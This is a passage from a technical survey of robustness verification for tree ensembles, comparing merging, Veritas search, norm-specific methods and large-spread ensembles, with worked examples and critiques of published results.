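The certified radius is between 66% and 100% of r*, although no group contains more than nine trees. On HIGGS, a particle-physics dataset, the method divides 300 trees into 75 groups of four and reaches 79% of r* in 1.29 seconds. The linear relaxation took 50 minutes on the same dataset and gave a much looser bound. Small groups probably suffice because the radii are small, which leaves few thresholds inside the region and only one or two reachable leaves in most trees.

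Figures with asterisks are averages over 50 inputs, and all others are averages over 500. The solver was too slow to run on all 500, since at 68 minutes each, 500 HIGGS inputs would take about 24 days one after another. On the four datasets with asterisks, the share of r* therefore compares averages over different sets of inputs. These averages can easily differ for that reason alone, so the 100% for MNIST does not show that the bound is exact there.

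The published speed-up for ijcnn1 is also inconsistent with the published times. The paper gives it as 4.6, but 4.64 seconds divided by the merging time of 0.101 seconds is about 46. The speed-up may be a misprint, or the merging time may be, since 1.01 seconds would give 4.6. The other speed-ups agree with the published times.

The tree counts for models with several classes may be per class, since Covtype's 80 trees cannot be divided equally among its seven classes.

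Dynamic programming improved the bound only slightly, and its effect on running time varied. Chen and colleagues merged less on some models to save time. On ijcnn1, using one level instead of two gave a bound of 0.027 in 0.053 seconds, tighter and faster than the simple sum. On HIGGS, with the same groups of four, the bound rose only from 0.0022 to 0.0023, while the time rose from 1.29 to 22.1 seconds. On webspam, the bound stayed at about two thirds of r*, but took eight times as long to compute.

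### Objections to merging

Devos and colleagues, who call the method Merge, object that its steps are too coarse. Merging K trees in pairs reaches a single group in at most log₂ K steps, rounded up, or nine steps for 300 trees. Each step takes far more computation than the one before, so the algorithm stalls after a few. For example, if each tree has three reachable leaves and all of them overlap, each group has 9 pseudo-nodes after one level, 81 after two, 6,561 after three and about 43 million after four. The settings in the table are consistent with this objection, since none uses more than three levels.

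Chen and colleagues plot the certified radius against the number of levels. The radius converges to r* as the levels increase, and it is tighter with groups of four than with groups of two. But both models in the plot have only 20 trees, which form a single group after five levels of merging in pairs, or three levels of merging in threes or fours. The result is then exact by construction, so the radius had to reach r* within the plot's six levels. The plot does not show how close the bound would get on a model with 300 trees, where the method has to stop well before all the trees are merged.

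Chen and colleagues' published timing plot covers only small values of T (the number of trees per group) and L (the number of levels), on one dataset. It includes T = 2 with L = 1 or 2, and T = 3 with L = 1, for models with 20 to 100 trees. In all three settings, the running time grew more slowly with the number of trees than the integer program's did.

Another reviewer noted that the bounds in the convergence plot are much closer to r* for the robustly trained model than for the ordinary one, but the two models were trained on different datasets. Across the nine datasets, with the same T and L, robust training brought the bound closer to r* on five and moved it further away on four.

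Devos and colleagues also object that no heuristic guides the merging, so most of the work does not improve the bound. In the running example, merging trees 1 and 3 does not improve it. When only the sign of the score matters, a verifier can avoid some of this work by deleting any pseudo-node whose weight plus the highest weights of all other groups is below zero, because no counterexample can use such a node. In the running example at ε = 0.1, merging trees 1 and 2 gives pseudo-nodes with weights −0.2, −2.2 and −0.2. The highest leaf of tree 3 is +0.4, so the verifier can delete the −2.2 pseudo-node before the next merge. The published pseudocode keeps every pseudo-node.

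A positive bound alone is inconclusive until Merge has merged all trees into one group. The verifier can sometimes find a counterexample earlier by checking whether the highest pseudo-nodes of all groups overlap in pairs. If they do, then by the pairwise-overlap proof some input reaches them all, so the bound is exact and every input in their shared box is a counterexample. At ε = 0.1, the −0.2 pseudo-node for x1 ≤ 0.45 overlaps the +0.4 leaf of tree 3, and every input in their shared box scores +0.2.

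In other cases, a separate attack has to provide the upper bound on r*. On webspam, the range between the bounds was wide because the attack described in the first section needed an average change about 54 times the certified radius. Veritas replaces the levels with a guided search and gave a tighter bound than Merge in all of Devos and colleagues' MNIST robustness checks.

### Norms other than L-infinity

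The L-infinity norm lets every feature change by up to ε at the same time. The L1 norm limits the sum of the absolute changes, the L2 norm limits the Euclidean distance, and the L0 norm limits how many features change. The L0 norm suits an attacker who can alter only a few fields of a record but can set them to any value.

For these norms the region is not a box, so the pairwise-overlap proof still holds for the leaf boxes but not for the region. Leaf boxes can overlap one another, and each can overlap the region, even when the intersection of the leaf boxes lies outside the region. *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) shows this for an L1 region.

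The running example has the same problem. Suppose the input is (0.5, 0.5) and the L1 region has radius 0.1. The box x1 ≤ 0.45 is 0.05 away and the box x2 > 0.58 is 0.08 away, so both overlap the region. Reaching their intersection requires both changes, a total of 0.13, so the intersection lies outside the region. Without a check that the intersection also overlaps the region, the method would keep the combination that scores +0.2 and leave a robust prediction undecided, even after merging every tree. Skipping the check would never produce a false certificate, because keeping extra combinations can only raise the bound.

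Wang and colleagues add the missing check. They compute the distance from the input to a box as in the single-tree method, but combine the feature changes in the chosen norm instead of taking the largest. This takes time proportional to the number of features. The adapted method discards every leaf whose box is further than ε from the input, forms cliques as before, and then discards every clique whose shared box is further than ε from the input. The remaining steps stay the same.

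The bound is harder to tighten than for L-infinity, because all features now share one budget. Each group can spend the whole budget on its own features, and step 5 then adds up the results. For the L1 region with radius 0.1, the running example gives:

| Trees merged | Highest weight in each group | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1.0, +0.8, +0.4 | +2.2 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.2, +0.4 | +0.2 |
| 1 and 3 | +0.7, +0.8 | +1.5 |
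| 2 and 3 | +0.5, +1.0 | +1.5 |
| All three | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Merging trees 1 and 2 gives the exact score for an L-infinity region, but under L1 it lets the attacker change x1 by 0.05 and x2 by a further 0.08. Only merging all three trees certifies the input. Merging trees that test different features can therefore help under L1 but not under L-infinity.

An L-infinity certificate also covers the L1 and L2 regions of the same radius, because these lie inside the L-infinity region. But it can be much weaker than a certificate computed directly for L1 or L2. In the running example, r* is 0.08 for L-infinity, about 0.094 for L2 and 0.13 for L1.

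The shared budget also makes the problem computationally harder. A decision stump is a tree with a single split, like those in the running example. Exact verification of stump ensembles takes polynomial time for the L-infinity norm, but Wang and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete for every norm between L0 and L-infinity, including L1 and L2. Their proof uses the knapsack problem, which asks whether some set of items reaches a target value without exceeding a weight limit. Each item becomes a stump on its own feature. Moving the feature past the stump's threshold uses budget equal to the item's weight and lowers the score by the item's value, so an attack within the budget corresponds to a solution of the knapsack problem. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* reports a similar result for a restricted class of boosted models, where verification takes polynomial time for L-infinity and is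 NP-hard for other norms.

For stumps, Wang and colleagues therefore divide the budget into small steps and use dynamic programming to find the lowest score for each amount used. They round in the attacker's favour, so the bound is sound. Verified error is the share of test inputs without a proof that the prediction is correct and robust. On five datasets with 20 stumps per model, it was at most 0.1 percentage points above the exact value. The method was 40 to 120 times faster than integer programming.

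L0 robustness is easy to verify exactly for ensembles of decision stumps. The verifier finds the largest harmful score change each feature can cause, then adds up the k largest, where k is the number of features that may change. Training against L-infinity changes may give little protection under L0. Models trained this way had verified errors of 95.6% on breast-cancer and 100% on diabetes when one feature could take any value.

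For ensembles of 20 trees, Wang and colleagues merged groups of three over two levels and compared the L1 results with integer programming:

| Dataset | ε (L1) | Verified error, exact | Verified error, merging | Time, exact | Time, merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 0.3 | 8.03% | 8.03% | 0.036 s | 0.012 s |
| diabetes | 0.05 | 33.12% | 33.12% | 0.027 s | 0.012 s |
| Fashion-MNIST shoes | 0.1 | 10% | 10% | 0.091 s | 0.011 s |
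| MNIST, 1 vs. 5 | 0.3 | 4.20% | 4.20% | 0.088 s | 0.011 s |
| MNIST, 2 vs. 6 | 0.3 | 8.60% | 8.80% | 0.098 s | 0.012 s |

The two methods agree almost completely, but these were easy problems. The models had been trained for robustness, the exact solver needed less than a tenth of a second per input, and two levels of merging reduced the 20 trees to three groups. The results also cover only one radius per dataset. A bound can match the exact verified error at that radius while certifying a smaller radius for many individual inputs. The experiments don't test how loose the L1 bound becomes with hundreds of trees, where many more groups would each use the full budget.

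## Searching for the worst case with bounds at any time

Merging improves its bound only when it finishes a level, and the next level may exhaust the memory. Veritas, the verifier by Devos and colleagues, searches for the highest-scoring output configuration one leaf at a time. It has a valid upper bound on the worst-case score from the start and usually tightens that bound as it runs, so the user can stop the search at any point.

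### One leaf at a time

A search state in Veritas fixes one leaf in each of the first m trees. The boxes of these leaves must share an input in the perturbation region, and their intersection is the state's box. The search starts from a state with no leaves chosen. To expand a state, Veritas creates one new state for each leaf of tree m + 1 whose box overlaps the state's box. A state with a leaf for every tree is an output configuration.

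Each state s has an estimate of the best score it can still lead to:

f(s) = g(s) + h(s)

Here g(s) is the sum of the leaf values chosen so far. To compute h(s), Veritas finds the highest value in each remaining tree among the leaves whose boxes overlap the state's box, and adds these values up. The estimate may be too high because the boxes of the leaves with these values may not overlap one another.

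Veritas keeps a list of open states, meaning those it has not yet expanded. At each step it removes the state with the highest estimate and adds that state's expansions to the list. This adapts A*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest routes, to search for the highest total.

In the running example at ε = 0.07, the empty state has the estimate 1.0 + 0.8 − 0.3 = +1.5, which is the tree-by-tree sum. Expanding it gives two states:

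- With the +1.0 leaf of tree 1, x1 is at most 0.45, so tree 2 can add only −1.2. The estimate is 1.0 − 1.2 − 0.3 = −0.5.
- With the −1.0 leaf, tree 2 can still add +0.8. The estimate is −1.0 + 0.8 − 0.3 = −0.5.

One expansion therefore lowers the upper bound from +1.5 to −0.5, which proves the prediction robust. At ε = 0.1 the search ends with a counterexample:

| Expansion | State expanded | New states and their estimates | Upper bound |
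|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | empty state: +2.2 | +2.2 |
| 1 | empty state | (+1.0): +0.2; (−1.0): +0.2 | +0.2 |
| 2 | (+1.0) | (+1.0, −1.2): +0.2 | +0.2 |
| 3 | (+1.0, −1.2) | (+1.0, −1.2, +0.4): +0.2; (+1.0, −1.2, −0.3): −0.5 | +0.2 |

The state (+1.0, −1.2, +0.4) has a leaf for every tree, so its estimate, +0.2, is an exact score. No open state has a higher estimate, so +0.2 is the worst-case score. The state's box is the same box of counterexamples that splitting the region gave earlier.

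### Why the bound is valid at every step

The open states together cover the region, as the boxes do in VoTE and Silva, so every output configuration extends some open state and scores no more than that state's estimate. The highest estimate is therefore an upper bound on the worst-case score at every step, and it never rises. When a complete state has the highest estimate, its score is the exact worst case.

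Veritas can stop and certify an input as soon as the highest estimate falls below zero. As in Silva, the best-first order does not speed up the proof for a robust input. It does give a useful bound if the search has to stop early. It also uses more memory, because the open list can become very long, whereas a depth-first search only has to store its current path and the branches beside it.

The estimate takes a lot of computation because, for each new state, Veritas compares the state's box with the leaves of all remaining trees. For 300 trees with 64 leaves each, this takes up to 19,200 comparisons. In the worst case, the number of states grows exponentially with the number of trees, as it does for merging. In practice, Veritas can reach a large combination of leaves without first listing all the smaller ones.

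*Robustness Verification of Multi-Class Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Cascioli and Davis, 2024) describes a more flexible version in which each state is a box. A tree counts as resolved when only one of its leaves overlaps the box, even if the search has not expanded it. In the running example at ε = 0.07, the box x1 ≤ 0.45 resolves all three trees, so the search reaches a complete state after one expansion instead of three.

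This version can expand the trees in any order, and the order affects how fast the bound falls. At ε = 0.1, expanding tree 3 first gives estimates of +2.2 and +1.5, so the upper bound does not improve. Expanding tree 1 first lowers it to +0.2.

### Finding counterexamples sooner

With the ordinary estimate, the search can spend a long time on states that have few leaves chosen. Their estimates are the most optimistic, because many trees still contribute their highest reachable leaf. To reach complete states sooner, Devos and colleagues reduce the weight of the estimated part:

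f(s) = g(s) + w · h(s), with w above 0 and at most 1

In the running example at ε = 0.1, the two states after the first expansion tie at +0.2. With w = 0.5, their estimates become +0.6 and −0.4, because the first state's accumulated +1.0 still counts in full.

Any complete state the search finds is a real output configuration, so its score is a lower bound on the worst-case score. If the score is positive, the state's box contains counterexamples. Veritas can then increase w and continue with the same open list to look for a higher score.

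Devos and colleagues state that if the weighted search returns the score S, the worst-case score is at most S / w. This is true if no leaf value is negative. Any better configuration extends an open state with g + w · h ≤ S, and its score is at most g + h. Since g is not negative, w · (g + h) ≤ g + w · h ≤ S, so the better score is at most S / w.

The claim can fail when leaf values are negative. In the running example at ε = 0.07, the weighted search with w = 0.5 finds the true worst-case score of −0.5. Dividing this score by w gives −1.0, which is not an upper bound on −0.5.

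The mistake can also produce a false certificate. In one example, two trees both split the same feature at x ≤ 0.5. Tree A outputs −2.0 on the left and −0.1 on the right, while tree B outputs +2.5 and −0.3. The input x = 0.6 scores −0.4, and any input on the left scores +0.5. With w = 0.5, the left leaf of tree A has the estimate −2.0 + 1.25 = −0.75, and the right leaf has −0.1 − 0.15 = −0.25. The search follows the right leaf and returns −0.4. Dividing by w gives −0.8, so a verifier that relied on this value would certify a prediction that can flip.

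Shifting the leaf values fixes this. For each tree, add a constant that makes its lowest leaf zero, and subtract the total c of these constants at the end. The upper bound on the original score is then

S / w + c · (1/w − 1)

For the running example, c = 1.0 + 1.2 + 0.3 = 2.5, and the bound at ε = 0.07 becomes −1.0 + 2.5 = +1.5, which is correct but no better than the starting bound. With 300 trees that each need a shift of 0.1, even w = 0.9 adds about 3.3 to the bound.

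The 2021 paper gives neither a sign condition nor a shift. Devos and colleagues describe the shift in a footnote to their multi-class work, where they use it to prove a property of the estimate. They move the subtracted total into the model's base score, which is part of g in that version. A negative base score would invalidate the argument above, so a verifier that divides by w has to exclude the base score from the division.

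A simpler solution is to store the ordinary estimate of each open state alongside the weighted one. The highest ordinary estimate, or the best score found if that is higher, is a valid upper bound whatever the signs. Devos and colleagues prefer the upper bounds from the unweighted search because these usually converge faster and more smoothly. They use the weighted search mainly to find complete states quickly. Their robustness results therefore probably do not depend on the faulty claim.

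The multi-class paper describes a different relaxation. The search finds all open states whose estimates are within a fixed tolerance of the highest one, then uses a second rule to choose which of them to expand, such as picking the deepest. If the tolerance is a difference in score, the first complete state selected is at most that far below the worst-case score, even when scores are negative.

### From search time to a certified radius

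To find a radius, Veritas runs the usual binary search over ε. If time or memory runs out while the upper bound is still at or above zero, the search moves on to a smaller ε. Stopping early can therefore give a smaller certified radius, but the radius is still valid. In the running example, the tree-by-tree sum, which needs no expansions, certifies radii up to 0.05. With one expansion per query, the upper bound is −0.5 for 0.05 < ε ≤ 0.08, so the certified radius rises to 0.08, which is r*.

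A counterexample box can also shorten the search. The box found at ε = 0.1 contains inputs just over 0.08 from (0.5, 0.5), so the upper end of the search interval can drop from 0.1 to 0.08. Using (0.40, 0.60), another input in the box, would not lower it.

Deleting open states to save memory makes the verifier unsound, just as deleting boxes does, unless it stores the highest estimate among the deleted states and never reports an upper bound below that estimate.

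### Comparison with merging and integer programming

In their 2021 paper, Devos and colleagues compared Veritas with Chen and colleagues' merging code and with their own version of Kantchelian and colleagues' integer program, which they solved with Gurobi. They trained XGBoost models with the same numbers of trees and depths as Chen and colleagues, but tuned the learning rate. Veritas had a memory limit of 1 GB and never used more than 150 MB. Merging often failed with 4 GB, so they allowed it 8 GB.

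The table shows averages per input. The two middle columns give the certified radius as a share of r*. For the image datasets, r* is in units of pixel intensity.

| Dataset | Trees | Inputs | r* | Merging | Veritas | Time, integer program | Time, merging | Time, Veritas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| covtype | 80 | 500 | 0.00796 | 56.9% | 99.2% | 37.3 s | 2.88 s | 0.51 s |
| HIGGS | 300 | 100 | 0.00183 | 46.3% | 88.1% | 2,640 s | 2.87 s | 1.45 s |
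| ijcnn1 | 60 | 500 | 0.0212 | 90.0% | 99.5% | 9.31 s | 2.82 s | 0.33 s |
| webspam | 100 | 500 | 0.00119 | 68.5% | 94.7% | 36.2 s | 1.17 s | 1.34 s |
| MNIST | 200 | 900 | 10.4 | 83.5% | 85.5% | 30.2 s | 4.26 s | 2.21 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | 200 | 900 | 8.07 | 86.8% | 90.8% | 85.2 s | 0.25 s | 6.47 s |
| MNIST, 2 vs. 6 | 1,000 | 500 | 6.74 | 91.7% | 95.1% | 0.66 s | 0.07 s | 1.60 s |

Veritas certified a larger average radius than merging on every dataset. The difference was largest on covtype and HIGGS, two of the tabular datasets, and small on the image datasets. Devos and colleagues report that Veritas came within 5% of r* on four datasets. By their figures it did so on only three, because it fell 5.3% short on webspam.

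Veritas was faster than merging on four of the seven datasets but slower in total. Multiplying the average times by the number of inputs gives totals of about 2.7 hours for Veritas, 2.2 hours for merging and 114 hours for the integer program. Fashion-MNIST accounts for most of Veritas's total, and the 100 HIGGS inputs account for 73 of the integer program's 114 hours.

The running time of merging is hard to predict. On covtype it averaged 2.88 seconds with a standard deviation of 32.2, so a few inputs took far longer than the rest. Veritas had a standard deviation of 0.07 seconds. Changing the settings of merging also changes its running time in large jumps. On ten covtype inputs, merging pairs of trees over two levels took 0.43 seconds on average, and three levels took 11 seconds. With four levels, it reached the 8 GB memory limit after 8.5 minutes without producing a result.

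The exact solver was sometimes the better choice. For the 1,000-tree model that separates the digits 2 and 6, it found r* in 0.66 seconds, while Veritas took 1.6 seconds to find a lower bound. Devos and colleagues could not explain why this model was so easy for the solver. The solver was also faster than in Chen and colleagues' experiments on models of the same size, taking, for example, 85 seconds instead of 1,150 on Fashion-MNIST. A newer solver is one possible reason, but the models and computers also differed.

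The integer program's solver also has upper and lower bounds while it runs, but they usually stay far apart until just before it finishes, so stopping it early does not make it a good approximate method. Devos and colleagues found that stopping when the lower bound reached 80% of the upper bound would have saved 12 minutes of the 114 hours. Veritas came within 20% of r* in 82% of cases.

They also measured how many inputs each method handles within a given time, counting an input once the method had produced a radius whose error was below merging's average error on that dataset. Veritas handled more inputs than merging at all or nearly all time limits on five of six datasets. Merging was sometimes ahead at very short time limits on webspam and the two image datasets with ten classes, because its first level removes many leaf combinations without computing estimates.

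### What the 2020 experiments add

The first version of the paper describes different experiments, with time limits of 10 to 120 seconds and a memory limit of 4 GB. For MNIST, Devos and colleagues trained 50 trees of depth 5 and ran 1,260 binary searches of ten steps each. Veritas had the tighter bound at all 12,600 steps but found a larger certified radius in only 15.5% of the searches. In the others, the two methods found the same radius, because a tighter bound affects the search only if its sign is different. In 99% of cases, Veritas also proved that its radius was the best possible by finding a counterexample at the next whole pixel value.

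In a second set of experiments, the task was to find the highest score within randomly chosen ranges of the features, which could cover nearly the whole input space. The models had 25 to 500 trees of depth 3 to 8, and each method had 30 seconds. Veritas found the exact maximum three to five times as often as merging. The gap between its upper and lower bounds was at most half of the upper bound in over 95% of cases on three of the four datasets, and in 69% of cases on HIGGS. Merging achieved this in 3% to 11% of cases.

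This comparison of gaps is unfair to merging, which was not designed to give lower bounds. Devos and colleagues constructed a lower bound for it by adding the lowest value in each group, which can be far below the maximum even when the upper bound is tight. The gap also depends on the zero point of the scores, because adding a constant to every score changes the upper bound but not the difference between the bounds.

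The time Veritas needs to match merging's best upper bound is a better measure. Veritas matched that bound faster than merging in 98% of cases, and in 90% of cases on HIGGS. It was more than 1,000 times faster in 15% to 25% of cases.

### Constraints and pairs of inputs

Veritas can enforce constraints that a box cannot express by testing each state. The test must reject a state exactly when no input in its box satisfies the constraint. No extension of a rejected state can then satisfy the constraint either, so the upper bound remains valid. For a one-hot group, the test rejects a state as soon as its leaves require two of the columns to equal 1.

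Devos and colleagues used this search on a model that predicts how many views a YouTube video receives. The search could add a few words to a given title and description. Adding "album", "video" and "remix" to "epic" and "challenge" raised the prediction by almost five orders of magnitude.

In another test, they searched for the shots from outside the penalty area that a soccer model considers most likely to score. Some were next to the corner flags. The training data contained only 11 shots from there, of which 8 were goals, probably because the people who label the data record a kick from there as a pass unless it results in a goal or a save.

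The search can also compare two inputs by maximising the score difference T₂(x₂) − T₁(x₁) under constraints that link them, for example that two people differ only in age. It alternates between adding a leaf for x₂ and one for x₁. The estimate adds the highest reachable leaf values for x₂ and subtracts the lowest reachable ones for x₁. *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles* presents a separate method for verifying feature sensitivity, a closely related problem.

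The same kind of search often has to run for thousands of inputs. Cascioli, Devos and colleagues address this problem in *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*.

### Searching over all classes at once

For a model with several classes, comparing the predicted class with one rival at a time shows whether the prediction can change. For the prediction to change to a particular class, such as from "high risk" to "low risk" for a borrower, that class must beat all the others at the same input.

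Separate comparisons can fail to settle this. Devos and colleagues give an example of a forest with three trees, three classes and the features age, height and BMI. The leaves store class counts, and the class with the highest total wins:

| Age | Height | BMI | Class 0 | Class 1 | Class 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 175 | 20 | 15 | 6 | 18 |
| 32 | 201 | 20 | 16 | 20 | 8 |
| 51 | 204 | 20 | 18 | 19 | 13 |

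Class 0 beats class 1 in the first row and class 2 in the second, so both comparisons succeed, but no input receives class 0. Class 0 comes closest in the third row, where it falls one short.

The multi-class search therefore maximises the target's score minus the highest score of any other class. The estimate for a state is the highest sum the target can still reach, minus the largest of the lowest sums that the other classes can still reach. The estimate never understates the target's lead. In the example, the search starts with an estimate of 18 − 5 = 13 and ends at −1, which proves that the model never predicts class 0.

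Devos and colleagues tested how often separate comparisons leave the targeted question open. They used 500 correctly classified inputs from each of four test sets per dataset and tried every wrong class as the target. A result counted as inconclusive if the target could beat each rival separately but none of the inputs found received the target class. The times are averages per question:

| Dataset | Classes | Boosted: inconclusive | Boosted: all classes at once | Boosted: separate | Forest: inconclusive | Forest: all classes at once | Forest: separate |
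|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 7 | 8% | 0.16 s | 0.02 s | 9% | 0.17 s | 0.40 s |
| Bean | 7 | 7% | 0.77 s | under 0.01 s | 20% | 0.48 s | 0.13 s |
| MNIST | 10 | 9% | 0.84 s | under 0.01 s | 18% | 1.09 s | 1.13 s |
| Letter | 26 | 30% | 0.15 s | 0.02 s | 27% | 0.02 s | 0.21 s |
| Pendigits | 10 | 12% | 0.22 s | under 0.01 s | 17% | 0.03 s | 0.03 s |
| Sensorless | 11 | 13% | 0.36 s | under 0.01 s | 18% | under 0.01 s | 0.05 s |

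For boosted models, the multi-class search is slower than separate comparisons because it considers the trees of all classes, while each comparison involves the trees of only two. A forest has one set of trees for all classes, so the difference in time is smaller. Devos and colleagues chose models small enough to avoid timeouts, with 5 to 20 trees per class for boosting and 10 to 40 trees for forests, so the times do not show how the search would perform on larger models.

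They describe the inconclusive cases as incorrect results of the usual way of checking robustness. This overstates the problem, because the cases concern only targeted changes. Comparing the predicted class with each rival separately still answers the ordinary robustness question exactly, because the prediction changes wherever any rival beats the predicted class, even if a third class wins. Even for a targeted change, if the target class cannot win one of its comparisons, it cannot become the prediction.

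### Verifying policies made of trees

Veritas can also help verify sequences of decisions. Jain and colleagues study policies that use a tree ensemble for each action to choose what a planner or robot does next. A policy is unsafe if its actions can lead from a permitted starting state to an unsafe one, such as a collision, before the goal is reached.

The method, policy predicate abstraction, sorts the states into groups according to a list of yes-or-no conditions. For each action and each pair of groups, Veritas checks whether the policy can choose that action in some state of the first group and reach the second. These transitions form a finite graph. If no path leads from a starting group to an unsafe group, the policy is safe. A path to an unsafe group may not match any real run of the policy, because consecutive steps can rely on different states of the same group. In that case, the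 method adds conditions that split the groups and repeats the check.

Each check involves the states before and after the action. Jain and colleagues add the variables of the second state as extra features and link the two states with the penalty trees described earlier. For rules that contain "or", they add a helper variable for each linear constraint, because otherwise the number of separate queries could grow exponentially with the number of rules. Penalty trees probably loosen the estimate at first, because such a tree lowers a state's estimate only once the state's whole box violates the constraint.

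Researchers trained boosted models and forests of 5 to 30 trees to imitate neural networks on block stacking, transport, aircraft-parts logistics and robot navigation. Each verification run had 12 hours and 4 GB of memory. On the planning tasks, the tree policies usually chose the same actions as the networks, though the logistics task was sometimes hard to learn. Verifying the tree policies was almost always faster than verifying the networks, often by orders of magnitude. Some proofs for tree policies took seconds, while verification of the corresponding network was still undecided after 12 hours.

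The method using Veritas was faster than nuXmv, a general verification tool, on block stacking and mostly faster on transport. On logistics and on a version of transport with an extra input feature, some nuXmv algorithms were faster when the policy could choose only actions possible in the current state. On robot navigation, nuXmv ran out of time or memory in every configuration.

In the navigation task, the robot starts several steps from an obstacle and must not drive into it. For policies that imitate a safe network, the verification time did not grow with the number of steps. The trees that imitated an unsafe network were safe, because they turn the robot at the last step instead of driving forward. Jain and colleagues call this a coincidence of training. Their model of the robot allows more sensor readings than the real robot can receive, so a proof of safety also holds for the real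 robot, but an unsafe path may exist only in the model.

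## Ensembles that can be verified exactly in polynomial time

The verifiers described so far accept any trained ensemble, but exact verification takes exponential time for some ensembles. The alternative is to train only models whose structure rules out these hard cases. For L-infinity regions, it is enough to give every tree a single split or to keep the thresholds of different trees far apart.

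### Boosted stumps

The output of a stump depends on one feature. Grouping the stumps by feature therefore turns the score into a sum with one term per feature:

F(x) = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + g_d(x_d)

Each term is a step function of a single feature. In an L-infinity region, each feature varies independently within its own interval, so the worst-case score is the sum of the highest values that the terms reach in their intervals. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) uses this to verify boosted stumps exactly. For each feature, the algorithm sorts the thresholds inside the interval, steps through them while updating the total, and keeps the highest value. For T stumps, this takes time proportional to T log T, regardless of the number of features.

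All three trees of the running example are stumps. Trees 1 and 2 both test x1, so they form one term:

| Term | Range | Value |
|---|---|---|
| g₁ (trees 1 and 2) | x1 ≤ 0.45 | 1.0 − 1.2 = −0.2 |
| g₁ | 0.45 < x1 ≤ 0.55 | −1.0 − 1.2 = −2.2 |
| g₁ | x1 > 0.55 | −1.0 + 0.8 = −0.2 |
| g₂ (tree 3) | x2 ≤ 0.58 | −0.3 |
| g₂ | x2 > 0.58 | +0.4 |

For the input (0.5, 0.5), the worst-case score is −0.2 − 0.3 = −0.5 at ε = 0.07 and −0.2 + 0.4 = +0.2 at ε = 0.1. Both scores are exact, and the impossible pair of +1.0 and +0.8 is never counted because each value of x1 fixes the outputs of trees 1 and 2 together.

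The same calculation gives r* exactly. The worst-case score can change only when the region reaches another threshold. Here the thresholds are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.08 away. The worst-case score is −0.5 just beyond 0.05 and +0.2 just beyond 0.08, so r* = 0.08. Andriushchenko and Hein test the distances in increasing order, which takes time proportional to T² log T in the worst case. Because the worst-case score never falls as ε grows, a binary search over the sorted distances would also work, and would need about ten tests for 1,000 stumps.

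This separation fails for deeper trees, where the effect of one feature can depend on another. For these trees, Andriushchenko and Hein use the tree-by-tree sum from the first section as a bound. For ordinarily trained models, they compared the verified error from this bound with the robust error, which is the verified error that an exact verifier would give. They computed the robust error for trees of depth 4 with integer programming.

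| Dataset | ε | Stumps: test error | Stumps: robust error | Stumps: bound | Trees: test error | Trees: robust error | Trees: bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 0.3 | 2.9% | 98.5% | 100% | 0.7% | 81.0% | 81.8% |
| diabetes | 0.05 | 24.7% | 54.5% | 56.5% | 22.7% | 55.2% | 61.7% |
| cod-rna | 0.025 | 4.7% | 42.8% | 44.9% | 3.4% | 37.6% | 47.1% |

On these three tabular datasets, stumps had error rates 1.3 to 2.2 percentage points higher than the deeper trees. A stump model cannot learn, for example, that high debt matters only when income is low. A model that can be verified quickly is also not necessarily robust, as the breast-cancer row shows.

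Fast verification helps with training. Andriushchenko and Hein add each new stump to minimise the exact worst-case loss on the training data. This lowered the robust error of the stump ensembles to 10.9% on breast-cancer, 31.8% on diabetes and 22.6% on cod-rna, but raised their test error to 5.1%, 27.3% and 11.2%. For these stump ensembles, the tree-by-tree bound equals the exact robust error on all three datasets. For depth-4 trees trained against the bound, it exceeds the exact robust error by at most 0.1 percentage points.

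Whether stump ensembles can be verified exactly in polynomial time depends on the norm. Wang and colleagues verify L0 changes exactly in time proportional to T + d log d, but verifying L1 or L2 changes again leads to the knapsack problem described in the section on merging.

### Keeping thresholds apart

Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, allow deeper trees but restrict where the thresholds can lie. They call an ensemble large-spread for a given ε if any two thresholds v and v′ that different trees place on the same feature satisfy

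|v − v′| > 2ε

Thresholds within one tree can be any distance apart. The perturbation region is 2ε wide in each feature, so it contains thresholds on that feature from at most one tree. Perturbing the feature can therefore change the input's path in at most one tree.

Attacks on two different trees therefore change different features. If the attacker combines them, the input follows the same path in each tree as it did under the separate attack. In the graph used for merging, every reachable leaf of one tree overlaps every reachable leaf of the others, so every combination of reachable leaves, one from each tree, is possible.

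In the running example, the thresholds 0.45 and 0.55 on x1 are 0.10 apart, so the ensemble is large-spread only for ε below 0.05. At ε = 0.04 and the input (0.48, 0.5), x1 ranges from 0.44 to 0.52 and can cross only tree 1's threshold. The tree-by-tree sum is 1.0 − 1.2 − 0.3 = −0.5, and the input (0.44, 0.5) attains it. At ε = 0.07 and the input (0.5, 0.5), x1 can cross either threshold, so the tree-by-tree sum again includes the impossible pair.

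The ensembles of Calzavara and colleagues predict by majority vote over an odd number m of trees. The verifier, CARVE, works as follows for an input that the model classifies correctly:

1. In each tree, find the nearest leaf that votes for the wrong class, and record its distance if it is at most ε.
2. If fewer than (m + 1)/2 trees have such a leaf, the prediction is robust.
3. Otherwise, take the (m + 1)/2 smallest distances and combine them into one. For L-infinity this is their maximum, for L0 and L1 their sum, and for L2 the square root of the sum of their squares.
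4. The prediction can change exactly when the combined distance is at most ε.

The running time is proportional to N + m log m, where N is the total number of nodes and the m log m term comes from sorting the distances. For L-infinity, every recorded distance is at most ε, so their maximum is too, and counting the trees in step 2 is enough to answer the question.

CARVE assumes that the ensemble is large-spread. If it isn't, L-infinity certificates are still valid, although the tool may report attacks that don't exist, but L1 certificates can be false. For example, suppose two of three trees split x1 at 0.45 and both change their vote when x1 falls from 0.5 to 0.45. A single change of 0.05 flips both, but step 3 counts it twice and gets 0.10, so CARVE would certify the input at ε = 0.07. The spacing is therefore worth checking first, which only requires sorting each feature's thresholds.

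Calzavara and colleagues describe these as the first tree ensembles that can be verified in polynomial time, and state that the problem is NP-complete under any norm, even for stumps. In both cases they overlook boosted stumps under L-infinity, which Andriushchenko and Hein had already verified in polynomial time.

### Training a large-spread forest

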